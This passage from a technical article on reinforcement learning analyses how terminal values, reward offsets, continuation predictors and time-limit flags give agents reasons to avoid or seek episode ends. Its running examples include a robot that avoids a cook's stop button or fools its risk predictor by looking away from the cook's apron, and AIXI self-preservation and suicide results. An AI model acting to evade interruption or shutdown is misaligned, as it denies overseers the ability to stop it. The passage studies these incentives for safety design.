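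The drawback of MuZero's approach is that its value network combines the probability of ending and the terminal value T in one number. T appears only in the training targets, so changing it requires retraining the network. In Puppeteer, a designer could change T in the planning score and try the new setting immediately, although the learned values would still reflect the old one.

The search also depends on how long the model keeps the value constant after the end. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on five games, with a decoder that turns the model's internal states back into pictures. In one search tree for Gomoku, a game won by placing five stones in a row, White completed a row of five after Black had already won. The decoded pictures of such positions were blurry, a sign that the model had not learned to represent them, but White's late row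 did not affect the predicted value.

Guei and colleagues took 500 games from late in training, ran the model from the opening position of each game to its end and then for another 100 steps, and compared the predicted values with the real outcome. The values stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end, twice the 5 steps over which training unrolls the model. This is more impressive because the model had already run through a whole game, typically 30 to 40 moves, without being given a real board after the opening position.

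Positions past the end make up a growing share of the search tree in the last five or so moves of a game, and the share is larger in bigger trees, such as those with 1,600 simulations. A very deep search could therefore go beyond the 10 reliable steps. This did no visible harm in Gomoku, where larger searches kept improving play. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once searches reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suspect that errors in the predicted values built up, but they did not trace the drop to episode ends in particular. Gomoku is also an easy case because the winning row is visible on the board. The test does not cover ends that don't show in the observation, such as someone pressing a remote switch.

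### The prediction has to differ between actions

Even when continuing is worth more than ending, a planner can avoid an end only if some action makes it less likely. Suppose the detour also passes a gate with c = 0.5. The detour now scores 4.5 and the direct route 5.5, so the robot takes the direct route. Both scores are lower than they would be without gates, but the robot has no safer choice.

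When T = 0, a chance of ending that is the same at every step and for every action has exactly the same effect as a lower discount factor, because c and γ appear only as a product. With a 5% chance of ending at each step, γ = 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and a reward of 1 per step until the end is worth 6.9 instead of 10.

The constant hazard can still change what the agent does, although these changes do nothing to avoid the hazard itself. If a robot with γ = 0.9 can take a reward of 1 now or 3 in ten steps, it waits, because the later reward is worth 1.05. With the hazard, the later reward is worth only 0.63, so the robot takes the 1. The hazard also makes the robot accept more risk at the gate. If running on behind the gate is worth 6.9, the robot has less to lose there, and the threshold for taking the direct route falls from 0.89 to 0.84.

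Where the prediction does vary, its effect on a plan's score doesn't depend on why the episode might end. Take the delivery robot again, with c at 0.99 in the corridor and 0.90 in the kitchen, where the cook may press its stop button. If the rest of the episode is worth 10 and γ = 0.9, a step in the kitchen scores 0.9 × 0.09 × 10 = 0.81 less than a step in the corridor. The robot will give up to 0.81 of reward to avoid that step, and it would do the same if the extra risk came from a wet floor.

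The predicted risk may also change when the real risk does not. Suppose the predictor recognises danger by the cook's white apron. If the robot turns its camera away from the apron and the predicted probability of continuing rises to 0.99, the planner gains 0.81 points, even though the cook is still as likely to press the button. A model that remembers recent observations may avoid this mistake, but only if its training data include stops that came just after the robot had turned away. Without such data, the planner lowers the predicted risk by looking away, and the cook still stops the robot.

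### The end has to fall within the rollout or show in the value

If a planner looks three steps ahead and the gate is five steps away, its rollouts don't reach the gate. Every c in them is 1, so the end can lower the score only through the value estimate at the last predicted state. For a robot that will take the direct route, the correct value k steps before the gate is 10 − 4.5 × 0.9ᵏ, which is 5.95 at one step, 6.36 at two and 8.43 at ten. If the value estimate is accurate, the planner can steer the robot away in time. If the estimate is still 10, the end doesn't affect the score until the gate is within three steps, and by then the robot may have passed the last exit.

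Learned values estimate the return from following the agent's own policy. Once the policy reliably takes the detour at the fork, the value of arriving there is 9, and the values of earlier states reflect the smaller loss from the detour instead of the loss from being stopped. A value that barely drops before a dangerous place may mean either that the agent has missed the danger or that it has already learned to go around it.

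DreamerV3 can learn about ends beyond its 16-step horizon only through its critic. The critic trains mostly on imagined rollouts, but also on stored episodes, whose loss has a weight of 0.3. A real end can therefore lower the critic's estimates even when the world model doesn't predict it, but only if the stored data mark that end as a termination.

### The search has to try the alternative

The detour's score of 9 matters only if the planner samples the detour. TD-MPC2 searches locally, sampling action sequences around its current best guess. Suppose the detour requires a sharp turn, more than three standard deviations from the current average action. About 1 sampled sequence in 740 contains such a turn at a given step, and about 1 in 400 million contains one at each of three given steps in a row. TD-MPC2 reduces the problem by taking some of its candidate sequences from a learned policy,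 but that only helps if the policy already turns there.

The averaging can also cause trouble when detours to the left and right of the gate are equally good. The sequences that score well then fall into two groups, and their average runs straight through the middle. Over several rounds, chance will probably tip the search to one side, but while the two groups stay balanced, the planner may pick an action that none of its good plans contained.

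MuZero's search also depends on a learned policy, because its bonus for seldom-tried actions is proportional to the probability that the policy gives each action. If the policy gives the detour 1% and the direct route 99%, and the two have equal values so far, the search first tries the detour after about 99 simulations. MuZero uses 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, so in an Atari game it might never try the detour. The policy is trained to match how often the search visits each action, so the search tends to keep neglecting the detour.

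A learned model tends to be more reliable for familiar actions, which is a good reason to search mostly among them. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout, then compared the returns each agent's model predicted with the real ones. The model was less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that had gathered the training data. The learned policy steers the search towards actions for which the model is more reliable, and He and colleagues conclude that this partly makes up for the model's weakness.

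A search that stays close to familiar actions may overlook a safe detour around a predicted end. A wider search will find routes the agent has never taken, but some of them will look safe only because no training episode ended there.

### The alternative has to cost less than it saves

A planner avoids a predicted end when the reward it gives up, in present value, is less than the loss it prevents:

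cost of the alternative < γ(1 − c)(V′ − T)

The detour lowers the plan's score by 1 but avoids a loss of 4.5 at the gate. The robot would still choose a detour with up to five steps without reward, because running on afterwards would be worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9, more than the 5.5 of the direct route. With six such steps, the detour would be worth 5.3, so the robot would go through the gate despite the risk that the episode ends there.

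Timing also matters, because discounting shrinks a distant loss but not an immediate penalty. Suppose the only turn-off is here and carries an immediate penalty of 1, and the gate is k steps further on. Turning off prevents a discounted loss of 4.5 × 0.9ᵏ, which is 1.03 at 14 steps and 0.93 at 15. The robot therefore turns off if the gate is 14 steps ahead but carries on if it is 15, even with a perfect model and a search that considers both routes. If there were another turn-off just before the gate, the robot would take that one when it got there.

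## Why the worth of ending depends on the reward convention

The terminal value is zero because no reward follows the end of an episode, but whether zero is high or low depends on the value of continuing, which in turn depends on where the designer puts the zero point of the rewards. For example, to make a robot walk fast, one designer might give it a reward of 1 for every metre, while another might give it a reward of −1 for every second until it arrives. If a fall ends the episode, the robot loses all the reward it would still have earned under the first scheme, but avoids all the remaining penalties under the second.

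### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose the designer adds a constant b to every reward. In a task that never ends, every policy collects an extra

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

This amount is the same for all policies, so their ranking does not change.

When episodes can end, adding a constant b to every reward changes the return by an amount that depends on the episode's length. An episode of N steps gains b(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), and the value of the terminal state stays at zero. With γ = 0.9 and b = −2, the return falls by 20 for an endless episode but by 8.2 for one that ends after five steps. A negative constant therefore favours short episodes, and a positive one favours long episodes.

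Subtracting 2 from every reward is enough to reverse the robot's choice at the gate. With the original rewards, the direct route scored 5.5 and the detour 9, because the gate on the direct route ends half of all episodes and continuing to run after it is worth 10. After the subtraction, each step of running earns −1, so running forever is worth −10.

Direct route: −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (−10) = −5.5

Detour: −2 + 0.9 × 1 × (−10) = −11

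The robot now prefers the route that probably ends the episode, even though the gate and the continuation predictor are the same as before. If the gate never ended an episode, the shift would not change which route scores higher. The two routes would score −10 and −11 instead of 10 and 9, and the direct route would still be ahead by 1.

The robot switches to the direct route before ending becomes attractive in itself. If the designer subtracts only 0.8, running forever is still worth 2, but the direct route scores 1.1 and the detour 1.0. The robot would rather continue than end, but the loss it risks at the gate is too small to justify the reward it would give up by taking the detour. Once the designer subtracts more than 1, continuing is worth less than zero and the robot gains by ending. At a subtraction of 2, it would give up as much as 4.5 of reward to go through the gate.

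Shifting the terminal value T along with the rewards undoes the effect. An absorbing state that also gives a reward of −2 per step is worth −20. With T = −20, the direct route scores −14.5 and the detour −11, so the detour leads by 3.5, as it did originally. Setting T to zero is equivalent to treating the end of an episode as staying forever in a state with zero reward. That is a bad outcome if other states give a reward of 1 per step and a good one if they give −1.

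Far-sighted agents are sensitive to even small shifts in reward. At DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, subtracting 0.01 from every reward lowers the value of an endless run by 3.3. A designer might introduce such a shift with a small penalty for energy use, or with code that subtracts the average reward to keep the numbers in a convenient range. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless when T = 0, because every score changes by the same factor.

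### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this result for AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of a very capable agent.

The probabilities AIXI assigns to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Suppose its model gives one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other one 0.3. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and does nothing. The missing probability plays the same role as 1 − c in a continuation predictor. The timing differs slightly, because an agent that dies in their setting also misses the reward for its last action.

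Their Theorem 5 shows that every policy has the same value in such an environment as in one where the missing probability leads to an absorbing death state with reward 0. This is because a policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by their probabilities, so missing outcomes add nothing to it, just like outcomes with zero reward. The agent therefore acts as if death were worth zero, even though no one assigned it that value.

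Two further theorems follow from comparing the values of other actions with this zero. If all rewards are zero or more, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death (Theorem 7), because some other action is worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8), because every way of surviving is worth less than zero. Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore switches the agent from one behaviour to the other. Martin and colleagues conclude that the choice of range determines the strength of the agent's drive to preserve itself.

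The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The agent already knows the true probabilities of its environment.
- Rewards are bounded, and they all lie on the same side of zero.
- Death follows the action immediately and with certainty.
- In every situation, at least one action has a value other than zero.

The third assumption excludes most practical cases. For example, Theorem 7 does not cover small risks, so it does not rule out the gate robot accepting a 5% risk under the original rewards. Many designed tasks also mix rewards and penalties, and neither theorem applies to them.

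The first assumption matters because AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it can never observe its own death. Suppose it at first considers two worlds equally likely, one with a 10% risk of death per step and an otherwise identical one that is safe. After surviving 20 steps, it considers the safe world about 8 times as likely. Martin and colleagues prove that the risk it estimates on the path it takes shrinks towards zero, whatever the true risk. It can still believe in dangers it avoids, such as a cliff it never steps off. Agents that learn from many episodes do not have this problem, because the replay buffer keeps the terminal flags of the episodes that ended.

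The paper also suggests a use for negative rewards. An agent that prefers death might shut itself down once it became capable enough to do so, without anyone having to specify in advance what counts as too capable. Martin and colleagues point out that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and would need a reasonably safe way to end. For instance, a robot that gains from being stopped has a reason to behave badly enough that someone stops it.

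### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Sometimes a neural network supplies the rewards, so the designer doesn't choose the zero point. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), this network, called the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given step came from a human or artificial expert and not from the agent. The agent earns more reward the more its steps resemble the expert's. Two common formulas for the reward both rise with D, but −log(1 − D) is never negative and log D is never positive.

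*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that positive and negative reward formulas have different effects in GAIL, because GAIL implicitly gives a reward of zero after the episode ends. The positive formula gives the agent an incentive to stay in the episode, and the negative one gives it an incentive to leave.

Their example has a start, a middle state and a goal that ends the episode. The expert walks straight to the goal. The agent goes to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives the first move D = 1/2, because that move makes up half of the steps in both walks. It gives the final move D = 2/3 and the step back D = 0. With the positive formula and base-10 logarithms, the three rewards are about 0.30, 0.48 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's walk returns 0.77 and the detour 1.06. The imitator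 therefore earns more by turning back, even though the discriminator scores that step as one the expert would never take. The expert's walk would have the higher return only if the first move earned less than about 2% as much as the last one.

The same bias can make a learner look good. Kostrikov and colleagues ran GAIL on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, with an untrained discriminator that gave every step D = 0.5. The reward was therefore constant and carried no information about the expert. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The robot did well because it earned the reward only while it stayed up. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

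They fix this by learning a reward for the absorbing state as well. If the discriminator assigns it a reward of rₐ per step, the terminal value becomes rₐ/(1 − γ) instead of zero. The agent can then learn from the demonstrations whether the expert sought or avoided the end. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that designers have to program absorbing states into environments that lack them. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) raises a more serious problem. A task may have several kinds of end, only some of which count as success, and a single learned terminal reward does not distinguish between them.

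*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned the three-state example into two quick tests. In both, the agent can shuttle between two states for up to ten steps or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best behaviour is to keep shuttling in EarlyTerm+ and to end the episode in EarlyTerm−. Each algorithm learned from an optimal expert, with 15 training runs per task. Two public implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while a third did the opposite. All three implement the same published method, so whether the agent stayed or left depended on programming details that a user might never look at.

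The tests revealed a different problem in a method that learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of short clips. Its results varied between expert level and random from one training run to the next. The clips all had the same length, so adding a constant b to every reward would have changed both totals in a pair equally, and the comparisons therefore contain no information about b. According to Freire and colleagues, the reward kept its random initial values, and these determined whether the agent stayed or left.

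The GAIL implementations in these experiments have no world model or planner. But the bias comes from the returns, so a planner that used the same learned rewards and a terminal value of zero would have it too.

### An agent that walks into lava

A hand-written reward can have the same effect, even when it looks reasonable. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond. It also gains 0.1 for each health point it recovers and loses 0.1 for each point of damage. An episode ends when the agent runs out of health or steps into lava, and entering lava carries no penalty.

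Of 10,000 test episodes, 69.0% ended in lava. Accidents alone don't explain this figure well, because the agent had trained for 10 billion steps and completed most of the achievements in nearly every episode. The share was 78.0% in episodes where the agent had found a diamond and 64.2% in the others.

Naderi and colleagues explain the behaviour by the rewards that remain late in an episode. Once the agent has collected the achievements within its reach, it can gain more reward only by recovering health, which it must first lose. At γ = 0.99, losing a point of health reduces the return by 0.1, and regaining it ten steps later adds back only 0.09. Starving from full health loses the agent up to 0.9, whereas the lava carries no penalty.

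Just before entering lava, the agent was short of food, water or energy in 99.2% of cases, although its health was full in 57.2%. The predicted value of the state was negative in 71.84% of cases, so negative values cannot explain all the entries. Some of the others may have been accidents or the result of errors in the value estimates. A state's value is also an imperfect measure because it averages over everything the policy might do next, including stepping into lava. Whether lava is the better choice depends on whether the best other action is worth less than zero, the value of entering lava.

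Despite the paper's title, the agent is model-free. It is trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that trains a policy and a value function directly on real experience. The agent predicts no future states, has no continuation predictor and does not plan. By "world model", Naderi and colleagues mean knowledge of the game that is implicit in the value function, for instance that a diamond is useful only to an agent with an iron pickaxe. The study is therefore evidence about the reward scheme but does not test whether planners seek predicted ends. A planner with T = 0 and accurate negative values would have the same reason to choose the lava, and could find it by search without having tried it often during training.

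The researchers trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for every death, including death in lava, but no penalty for reaching the time limit. This agent stopped ending its episodes this way and did much better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant. The first agent had evidently been giving up reward it could have learned to earn. Its low estimates may have been partly self-fulfilling, since an agent that ends its episodes early gets little practice at what comes later. But the researchers trained each version only once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to chance.

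### Penalties on predicted ends

A penalty on the last step has the same effect on a plan's score as a lower terminal value, T. The designer has to set T low enough to make the agent avoid ends whatever the zero point of the rewards. The literature on model-based agents contains several answers to how low that is.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) uses penalised ends to keep an agent away from situations where its model is unreliable. It learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't correct its mistakes in the real environment. It trains four models of the environment and compares their predictions. Where they disagree by more than a threshold, MOReL treats the action as unknown and sends the imagined rollout to an absorbing state called HALT, which gives a reward of −κ at every step. These ends exist only in the model, and the agent would carry on in the real environment.

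In the theoretical version, κ equals the largest reward or penalty that the task allows, so HALT is worth as little as the worst possible run. A policy then cannot look much better in the model than it really is, except through errors in the start states or in the parts of the model that count as known. In practice, the researchers set the penalty 30, 50, 100 or 200 below the lowest reward in the data, depending on which worked best for the environment. They also compared MOReL, which trains a policy on imagined rollouts, with a version that lacked HALT. That version often improved at first and then got worse after a few hundred updates, which suggests that it was exploiting errors in the model. MOReL improved almost steadily. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of cutting the rollout short.

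A newer method of the same type, from *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also ends imagined rollouts in unfamiliar territory, but with a terminal value of zero instead of a large penalty. It still penalises uncertain steps before that point. Without the early ends, scores on three walking and running tasks fell from 107.0 to 93.5, 92.7 to 89.5 and 76.9 to 73.6. A zero end can therefore be useful, but an implementation detail helps here. The program raises any negative value estimate for the next state to zero, so an end can never look better than continuing. This is reasonable for robots that earn reward by moving forward. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, this adjustment would erase the difference between a goal two steps away and one twenty steps away.

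Setting T to the worst possible value of continuing doesn't guarantee that an agent avoids an end, because it might collect a lot of reward on the way there. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) work out how large the penalty has to be. In their example, a car heading towards a pedestrian gets so close, at such speed, that braking can no longer prevent the collision. They assume that a violation follows any such point of no return within H steps. After a violation, the agent stays in an absorbing state where the reward is −C per step, so T = −C/(1 − γ).

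The most an unsafe action can return is the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and −C forever after. The least a safe action can return is the lowest reward, r_min, forever. Multiplying both returns by 1 − γ, the unsafe action is worse if

r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ < r_min

Solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 0.106, so T must be below −10.6. If the point of no return can come 100 steps before the violation, C must exceed 1.73 and T must be below −173, because discounting shrinks the more distant penalty. A terminal value of zero is too high in both cases, even though no reward is negative, because in the worst case the safe alternative gives no reward while the car can collect 1 per step until it crashes.

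The formula also corrects for shifts in the rewards. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the ten-step example raises the threshold for C by exactly 2, to 2.106, which lowers the limit on T by 200. The shift lowers the value of continuing forever by the same amount, b/(1 − γ).

The proof assumes a deterministic environment and a designer who can say which states are violations. For a learned model, it also requires that the model's set of possible next states always includes the true one. The guarantee covers only states where at least one action is good enough under the most pessimistic prediction. The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested relaxes some of these conditions. It trains a policy on ten-step imagined rollouts, averages over several models instead of taking the worst case, and recalculates C from the rewards seen so far. It uses the designer's rule to identify violations,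 so the experiments test the penalty but not a learned continuation predictor.

The experiments used four simulated robots, without the "alive bonus" that three of the tasks normally include. This bonus is a constant reward for every step before the robot falls, so it is a positive b. With C = 0, the agent learned about as quickly but committed more violations. Larger values of C led to substantially fewer violations and slower progress on the task.

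Random environments are harder, because even the safest action carries some risk and a larger penalty lowers its score too. Thomas and colleagues sketch a formula for this case, where p is the risk at which an action counts as unsafe and q is the minimum chance that such an action leads to a violation within H steps. The formula divides by qγᴴ − p, so it works only if q is larger than p. But they also state that q can be at most p, so the formula never applies.

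*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach to random environments, for tasks without discounting. In its smallest example, every step gives a reward of −1, the goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state that ends the episode is one step away. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the best policy goes there, because its total reward is −1 rather than the −2 for reaching the goal. The goal becomes the better choice only when the penalty for entering the unsafe state exceeds 2.

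In general, Nangue Tasse and colleagues define the penalty as the range of possible rewards multiplied by D/K. D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, and K measures how much the agent's choices affect the chance of a safe end. The less control the agent has, the larger the penalty needs to be. Under the literal definition, K is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe from every state, which leaves the penalty undefined. In practice, they estimate the penalty from the highest and lowest values the agent has learned so far. They also find that an excessive penalty slows learning.

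All of these methods make the agent avoid whatever the designer marks as an end. If that includes someone pressing stop, a larger penalty gives the agent a stronger reason to avoid being stopped.

### Why neutral rewards do not remove the problem

Positive rewards favor continuing an episode, and negative rewards favor ending it. Shifting every reward by a constant can remove this bias in some tasks. It works for the gate robot because the robot earns the same amount at every step behind the gate. Subtracting exactly 1 from every reward makes running forever worth 0, the same as ending. The direct route then scores 0 and the detour −1, whatever the risk at the gate. In most tasks, the value of continuing differs from state to state, so no single constant can make all of those values zero.

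Take the delivery robot, and suppose that every step costs 1, a delivery earns 10 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. The value of continuing depends on how far the robot still has to go:

| Steps to the delivery | Value of continuing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 |
| 7 | 0.1 |
| 8 | −0.9 |
| 12 | −4.0 |

The robot loses by being stopped when it is seven or fewer steps from its delivery, and gains when it is farther away. In the kitchen, the cook raises the chance of being stopped at each step by 9 percentage points. If the next move will leave the robot three steps from its delivery, it will accept up to 0.44 less reward to make that move outside the kitchen. If the move will leave it twelve steps away, it will accept up to 0.33 less reward to make it in the kitchen.

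Changing the penalty per step only moves the point where the value of continuing changes sign. With a penalty of 0.5 instead of 1, that point lies between 11 and 12 steps from the delivery. With no penalty, continuing always has positive value, so the robot avoids being stopped however far it is from the delivery. Removing the delivery reward as well would make the robot indifferent to being stopped, but would also leave it no reason to deliver anything.

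The sign can also change as the agent learns, because its values depend on the rewards it expects. A method related to GAIL uses the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative and is zero when the discriminator cannot distinguish the agent from the expert. Early in training, the discriminator can easily distinguish the two, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that such agents commonly learn to finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

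In Crafter, the predicted value can change widely within a single episode. Naderi and colleagues plotted one episode in which it started high and had fallen close to zero by step 300, when the agent had nearly all the achievements. It rose briefly when a diamond came into view at around step 610. The agent has no memory of what it has already done, so the researchers suspected that its value function used the inventory to estimate how much reward was left. They swapped the inventories of early and late states from the same episode and left everything else unchanged. In 89.1% of the episodes, both states had a lower predicted value with the late inventory than with the early one. Two agents with the same health and food, standing beside the same lava, could therefore differ in whether they had a reason to step in because their inventories differed.

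## Time limits and bootstrapping past a cutoff

Most simulated robots train in episodes with a time limit, often 1,000 steps. The limit regularly returns the agent to a start state so that it sees varied situations. If the training data mark a timeout (a cutoff by the time limit) the same way as a fall, the error affects both the continuation predictor and the value function.

### The rule for timeouts

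Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed what is now the usual remedy. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the target for the value of s is

- r, if the environment itself ended the episode
- r + γV(s′), in all other cases, including a timeout

In partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent experiences part of an episode and uses a value estimate in place of the rewards after the cutoff. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step, γ = 0.99, and its normal walking state is worth 100. At a timeout, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so the estimate doesn't change. A learner that treats the timeout as a termination uses a target of 1 for the same state. If its inputs don't include the time, it can't tell the last step from the others, so its estimate settles on an average of the conflicting targets.

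The rule assumes that the time limit is not part of the task. If the task is a three-minute match, there is no reward after the limit, so the right target there is r. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the agent's input. The agent can then learn different values for the same position with a hundred steps left and with one step left.

### Three agents in a gridworld

Pardo and colleagues compare the options on a small grid with a goal in one corner that gives a reward of 50 and a goal in the opposite corner that gives 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and staying put gives 0. The agent starts in a random cell, and the episode ends when it reaches a goal or after three steps.

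| Agent | Target at the time limit | Sees time left | What it learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | r | No | Head for the nearest goal, even if it is too far away |
| Time-aware | r | Yes | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| Bootstrapping | r + γV(s′) | No | Head for the goal worth 50 |

The time-aware agent is right if episodes really last three steps, and the bootstrapping agent is right if the limit exists only for training. The standard agent is wrong in both cases. In cells that are not next to a goal, a third of its moves are the last of the episode, so it learns

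v(s) = ⅔(−1 + γ × value of the best neighbouring cell) + ⅓(−1)

The agent has learned a one-in-three chance of the episode ending at every step, although the real limit always comes at step three. At γ = 0.99, this lowers the value of a cell four steps from the large goal to 12.0, from the 44.6 it would have with only step penalties and discounting. If the same cell is next to the small goal, the agent goes there and gets 19. But it also sets out for goals it can't reach within three steps, and is penalized for those moves.

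A second example shows how an agent can exploit a known time limit. The agent starts in a safe state, where waiting earns nothing. It can jump once for a reward of 1, but it lands in a trap where every further step gives a reward of −1. A time-aware agent waits until the last step and then jumps, so the episode ends before it receives any penalty. The standard agent cannot learn this because the safe state looks the same at every step, so its best policy is never to jump. With bootstrapping at γ = 0.99, the trap has a value of −100 and jumping has a value of 1 − 99 = −98, so the agent stays in the safe state.

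A planner with an accurate continuation predictor and a clock would also jump at the last step, because c = 0 at that step removes the trap from the score. An agent trained on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, did something similar. With 300-step episodes and the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

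### Hopping for a million steps

With partial-episode bootstrapping, a Hopper agent trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Because the return included a value estimate at each timeout, it was higher when the episode ended in a state from which the agent could keep hopping.

In another experiment by Pardo and colleagues, a ball had to push a cube to a target, and then a new target appeared. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than the standard one.

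*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm and simulator, using ten training runs per setting. Bootstrapping past the limit helped most on Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes often last until the limit. HalfCheetah episodes don't end after a fall, so every cutoff in the data is a timeout.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in reinforcement learning. That is probably too strong as a general claim, because Pardo and colleagues point out that agents without a clock often do fairly well, for example when the time limit is so long that they hardly ever reach it, or when a low discount factor makes the lost reward small.

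### Separate flags in the software

A learner can apply the rule only if its data distinguish terminations from timeouts. Older versions of OpenAI Gym returned a single flag, "done", for both. Many programs multiplied the value of the next state by (1 − done), which set that value to zero at timeouts as well as terminations. According to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, in the Gymnasium documentation, Gymnasium has returned separate flags for termination and truncation since version 0.26. Programs should instead multiply the next state's value by (1 − terminated).

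The documentation also defines truncation more broadly than Towers and colleagues, who tie it to elapsed time. It includes any condition from outside the task, such as a robot going out of bounds, so a truncation can depend on what the agent does. A person pressing stop would also fit the definition, though the programmer still has to set the flag.

Even with the right flag, the learner needs the right next state. Training data often hold several episodes one after another, so the entry after a timeout may be the start of the next episode. If the learner bootstraps from that entry, it values a robot that timed out at the far end of a field as if the robot were back at the starting line. The software library *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026), which computes returns, therefore has the user supply the value of the state where the old episode stopped. Zehnder warns that mistakes in such calculations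 often produce plausible numbers instead of a crash. A world model trained across the same boundary could learn that robots jump back to the start after 1,000 steps.

### False hazards in a continuation predictor

Pardo and colleagues studied value functions, but the same termination labels also train a continuation predictor. If the data record timeouts as terminations, the predictor learns a false hazard, a chance of ending that has nothing to do with the state itself, and assigns it to the states the agent tends to occupy late in an episode.

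The size of the hazard depends on the agent's behaviour. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that stays in its start state for a whole episode of T steps. One of its T steps there is the last, so the apparent chance of ending in that state is 1/T. If the agent always leaves the state early, the apparent chance is zero, even though the environment is the same.

A false hazard that is the same everywhere mostly makes the agent more short-sighted. At γ = 0.997, a false hazard of 1 in 1,000 lowers the value of earning 1 per step forever from 333 to 250. A false hazard that varies by place can also change where the agent goes. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step in a corridor and 1.5 per step in a garden. Episodes last 200 steps, and the robot spends the last 10 in the garden. One garden step in ten is therefore flagged as an end, so the predictor learns a continuation probability of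 c = 0.9 there. With γ = 0.9, the true value of staying in the garden is 15, but the planner computes 1.5/(1 − 0.81) = 7.9. Staying in the corridor is worth 10, so the robot stops going to the garden.

The mistake can then last, because the robot collects no new garden data to correct it. Its episodes now end in the corridor, where the false hazard is only 1 in 200 and lowers the value to 9.6, still well above the garden's 7.9. Pardo and colleagues describe the underlying problem, which affects any learner that reuses old experience. When the agent's behaviour changes, timeouts occur in different states and the old records become obsolete. They tested this in a gridworld with a limit of 200 steps and a penalty of 1 per step. With timeouts recorded as terminations, performance fell quickly as the replay buffer grew. With bootstrapping at timeouts, learning was much faster and buffer size had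 little effect.

Because of the penalty in that gridworld, a false termination can also attract an agent. A timeout recorded as a termination gives a target of −1, even in a cell from which walking to the goal would incur a total penalty of 50. A planner using such labels could prefer to wander where earlier episodes timed out.

A predictor with a memory might avoid the false hazard by counting steps. DreamerV3's running summary of the episode could in principle keep this count, so the predictor could expect an end only at step 200. This would be correct for a task that really lasts 200 steps. If the limit were only for training, the planner, like the Hopper agent that threw itself forward, would learn to disregard everything after step 200.

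The simplest remedy is to train the predictor on terminations alone. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) does this for Atari games, using the end of the game as the training target and not truncations. Correct labels are especially important here because the loss gives each end a weight of 1,000. If one step in a thousand were wrongly labeled as an end, the predictor's raw output would be a 50% chance of ending. The paper calibrates the probabilities before using them in imagined rollouts. Calibration can correct for the weight, but not for false ends if the calibration data have the same wrong labels.

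PyTorch's *DreamerV3ModelLoss*, a ready-made training loss for Dreamer-style world models, gives the continuation loss a default weight of zero, so it doesn't train the predictor of episode ends. With that setting, the model learns neither false hazards from time limits nor real episode ends.

### Recording an interruption as a truncation

Pardo and colleagues state that their rule is valid for any early cutoff that does not come from the environment. A designer can therefore treat a stop-button press like a timeout. The value target becomes r + γV(s′), and the continuation flag for that step is 1.

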